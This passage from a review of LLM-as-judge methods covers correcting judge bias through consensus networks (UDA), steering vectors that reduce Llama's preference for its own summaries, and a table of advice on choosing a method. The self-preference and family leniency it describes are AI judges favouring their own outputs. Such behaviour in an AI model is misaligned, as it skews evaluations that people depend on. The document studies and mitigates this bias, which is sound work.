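Normally *K* is fixed, and the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. UDA uses a small neural network to set *K* and the result for each comparison, so that a suspect verdict counts for less. The network receives numerical representations of the two answers and of the judge's own answer to the same question, which show how closely each candidate resembles the judge's answer. It is trained to pull every judge's ratings towards the average of all the judges, which requires no human labels.

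Ten models judged one another's answers. The researchers trained the network on one set of questions and tested it on 100 new questions whose answers people had also judged.

| Ratings | Spread between judges (standard deviation) | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 194 | 0.651 |
| UDA | 71 | 0.812 |
| UDA without the judge's own answer | 66 | 0.510 |
| Plain average of the ten judges | – | 0.89 |

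The third row shows that judges can agree more and be less accurate. When the correction had no information about the judge's own answer, it brought the judges closest together, but their ratings matched people's less well than with no correction. The last row shows that anyone who already has ten judges does better by averaging them, so UDA is mainly useful for improving a single judge once a panel has supplied the training data. These correlations are rough because they come from ratings of only ten models.

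Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges share a bias, the consensus will contain it. Their simplified model of the method shows why. If the correction moves each judge part of the way to the average, then

new error = *α* × old error + (1 − *α*) × average error

where *α* is between 0 and 1. Suppose three judges overrate a model by 60, 30 and 0 points, and *α* is one half. Their errors become 45, 30 and 15, which still add up to 90, and the one accurate judge is now wrong. If the errors had been +60, −30 and 0, they would have become +35, −10 and +5, and the total size of the errors would have fallen from 90 to 50. The method removes the errors on which judges differ and keeps the ones they share.

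More elaborate voting has the same limit. Kohli tried both weighting judges by their accuracy and estimating their error rates from how often the judges agreed. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

### Altering the judge's internal activity

In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to remove self-preference by changing a model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model processes text. They compared Llama 3.1 8B's activations when it judged fairly with those when it wrongly preferred its own answer. They then added a multiple of the difference, called a steering vector, to the activations while the model was judging. They also used optimisation to search for a second vector that most reliably turned biased verdicts into fair ones.

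Llama compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and three outside judges voted on which was better. The table shows how many of Llama's original verdicts changed when the prompt didn't name the authors. Fine-tuning means further training on examples of good and bad verdicts.

| Method | Unjustified picks of its own summary | Justified picks of its own summary | Correct picks of the other summary |
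|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Steering by average difference | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Steering by optimisation | 97% | 47% | 50% |

Only changes in the first column are improvements. Both vectors reversed nearly all the unjustified picks, but the first also reversed most of the justified ones. The first vector seems mainly to have pushed Llama towards the other summary, regardless of which was better. Fine-tuning corrected fewer mistakes but was much better at leaving correct verdicts unchanged.

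A prompt that warned Llama about self-preference changed none of its unjustified picks. The same prompt reportedly changed all of the justified ones, which is hard to believe and makes the paper's other side-effect figures less certain. The experiment covered one small judge and one task, and the paper's method requires access to a model's activations, which users of closed models don't usually have. Some of the "unjustified" picks may have been ordinary mistakes that Llama would have made with anyone's summary.

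### Choosing a method

In the table, a strong judge is one that answers most of the questions correctly itself. "Judgement" marks advice that no experiment has tested directly.

| Situation | What to do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable answer, strong judge | Supply a verified answer. If there is none, have the judge solve the question without seeing the candidate, then compare the answers. | Lin found that the official answer did nearly all the work of a rubric. Zhou's judge accepted very few wrong answers when it solved the problems first. |
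| Checkable answer, weak judge | Supply a verified answer, and don't use the judge's own as the standard. If there is none, find a stronger judge. | Krumdick and colleagues found that on questions GPT-4o had missed, a human-written answer improved its grading far more than its own answer did. Finding a stronger judge is a judgement. |
| Open-ended answer | Average several judges, and have people check a sample. | In the test by Zhang and colleagues, the average matched human ratings better than single judges did. The human check is a judgement, because judges can share a bias. |
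| Judge is also a contestant | Exclude it and its family from judging its answers, and adjust for each judge's strictness. | Judgement, supported by the leniency within families that Pombal and colleagues found. |
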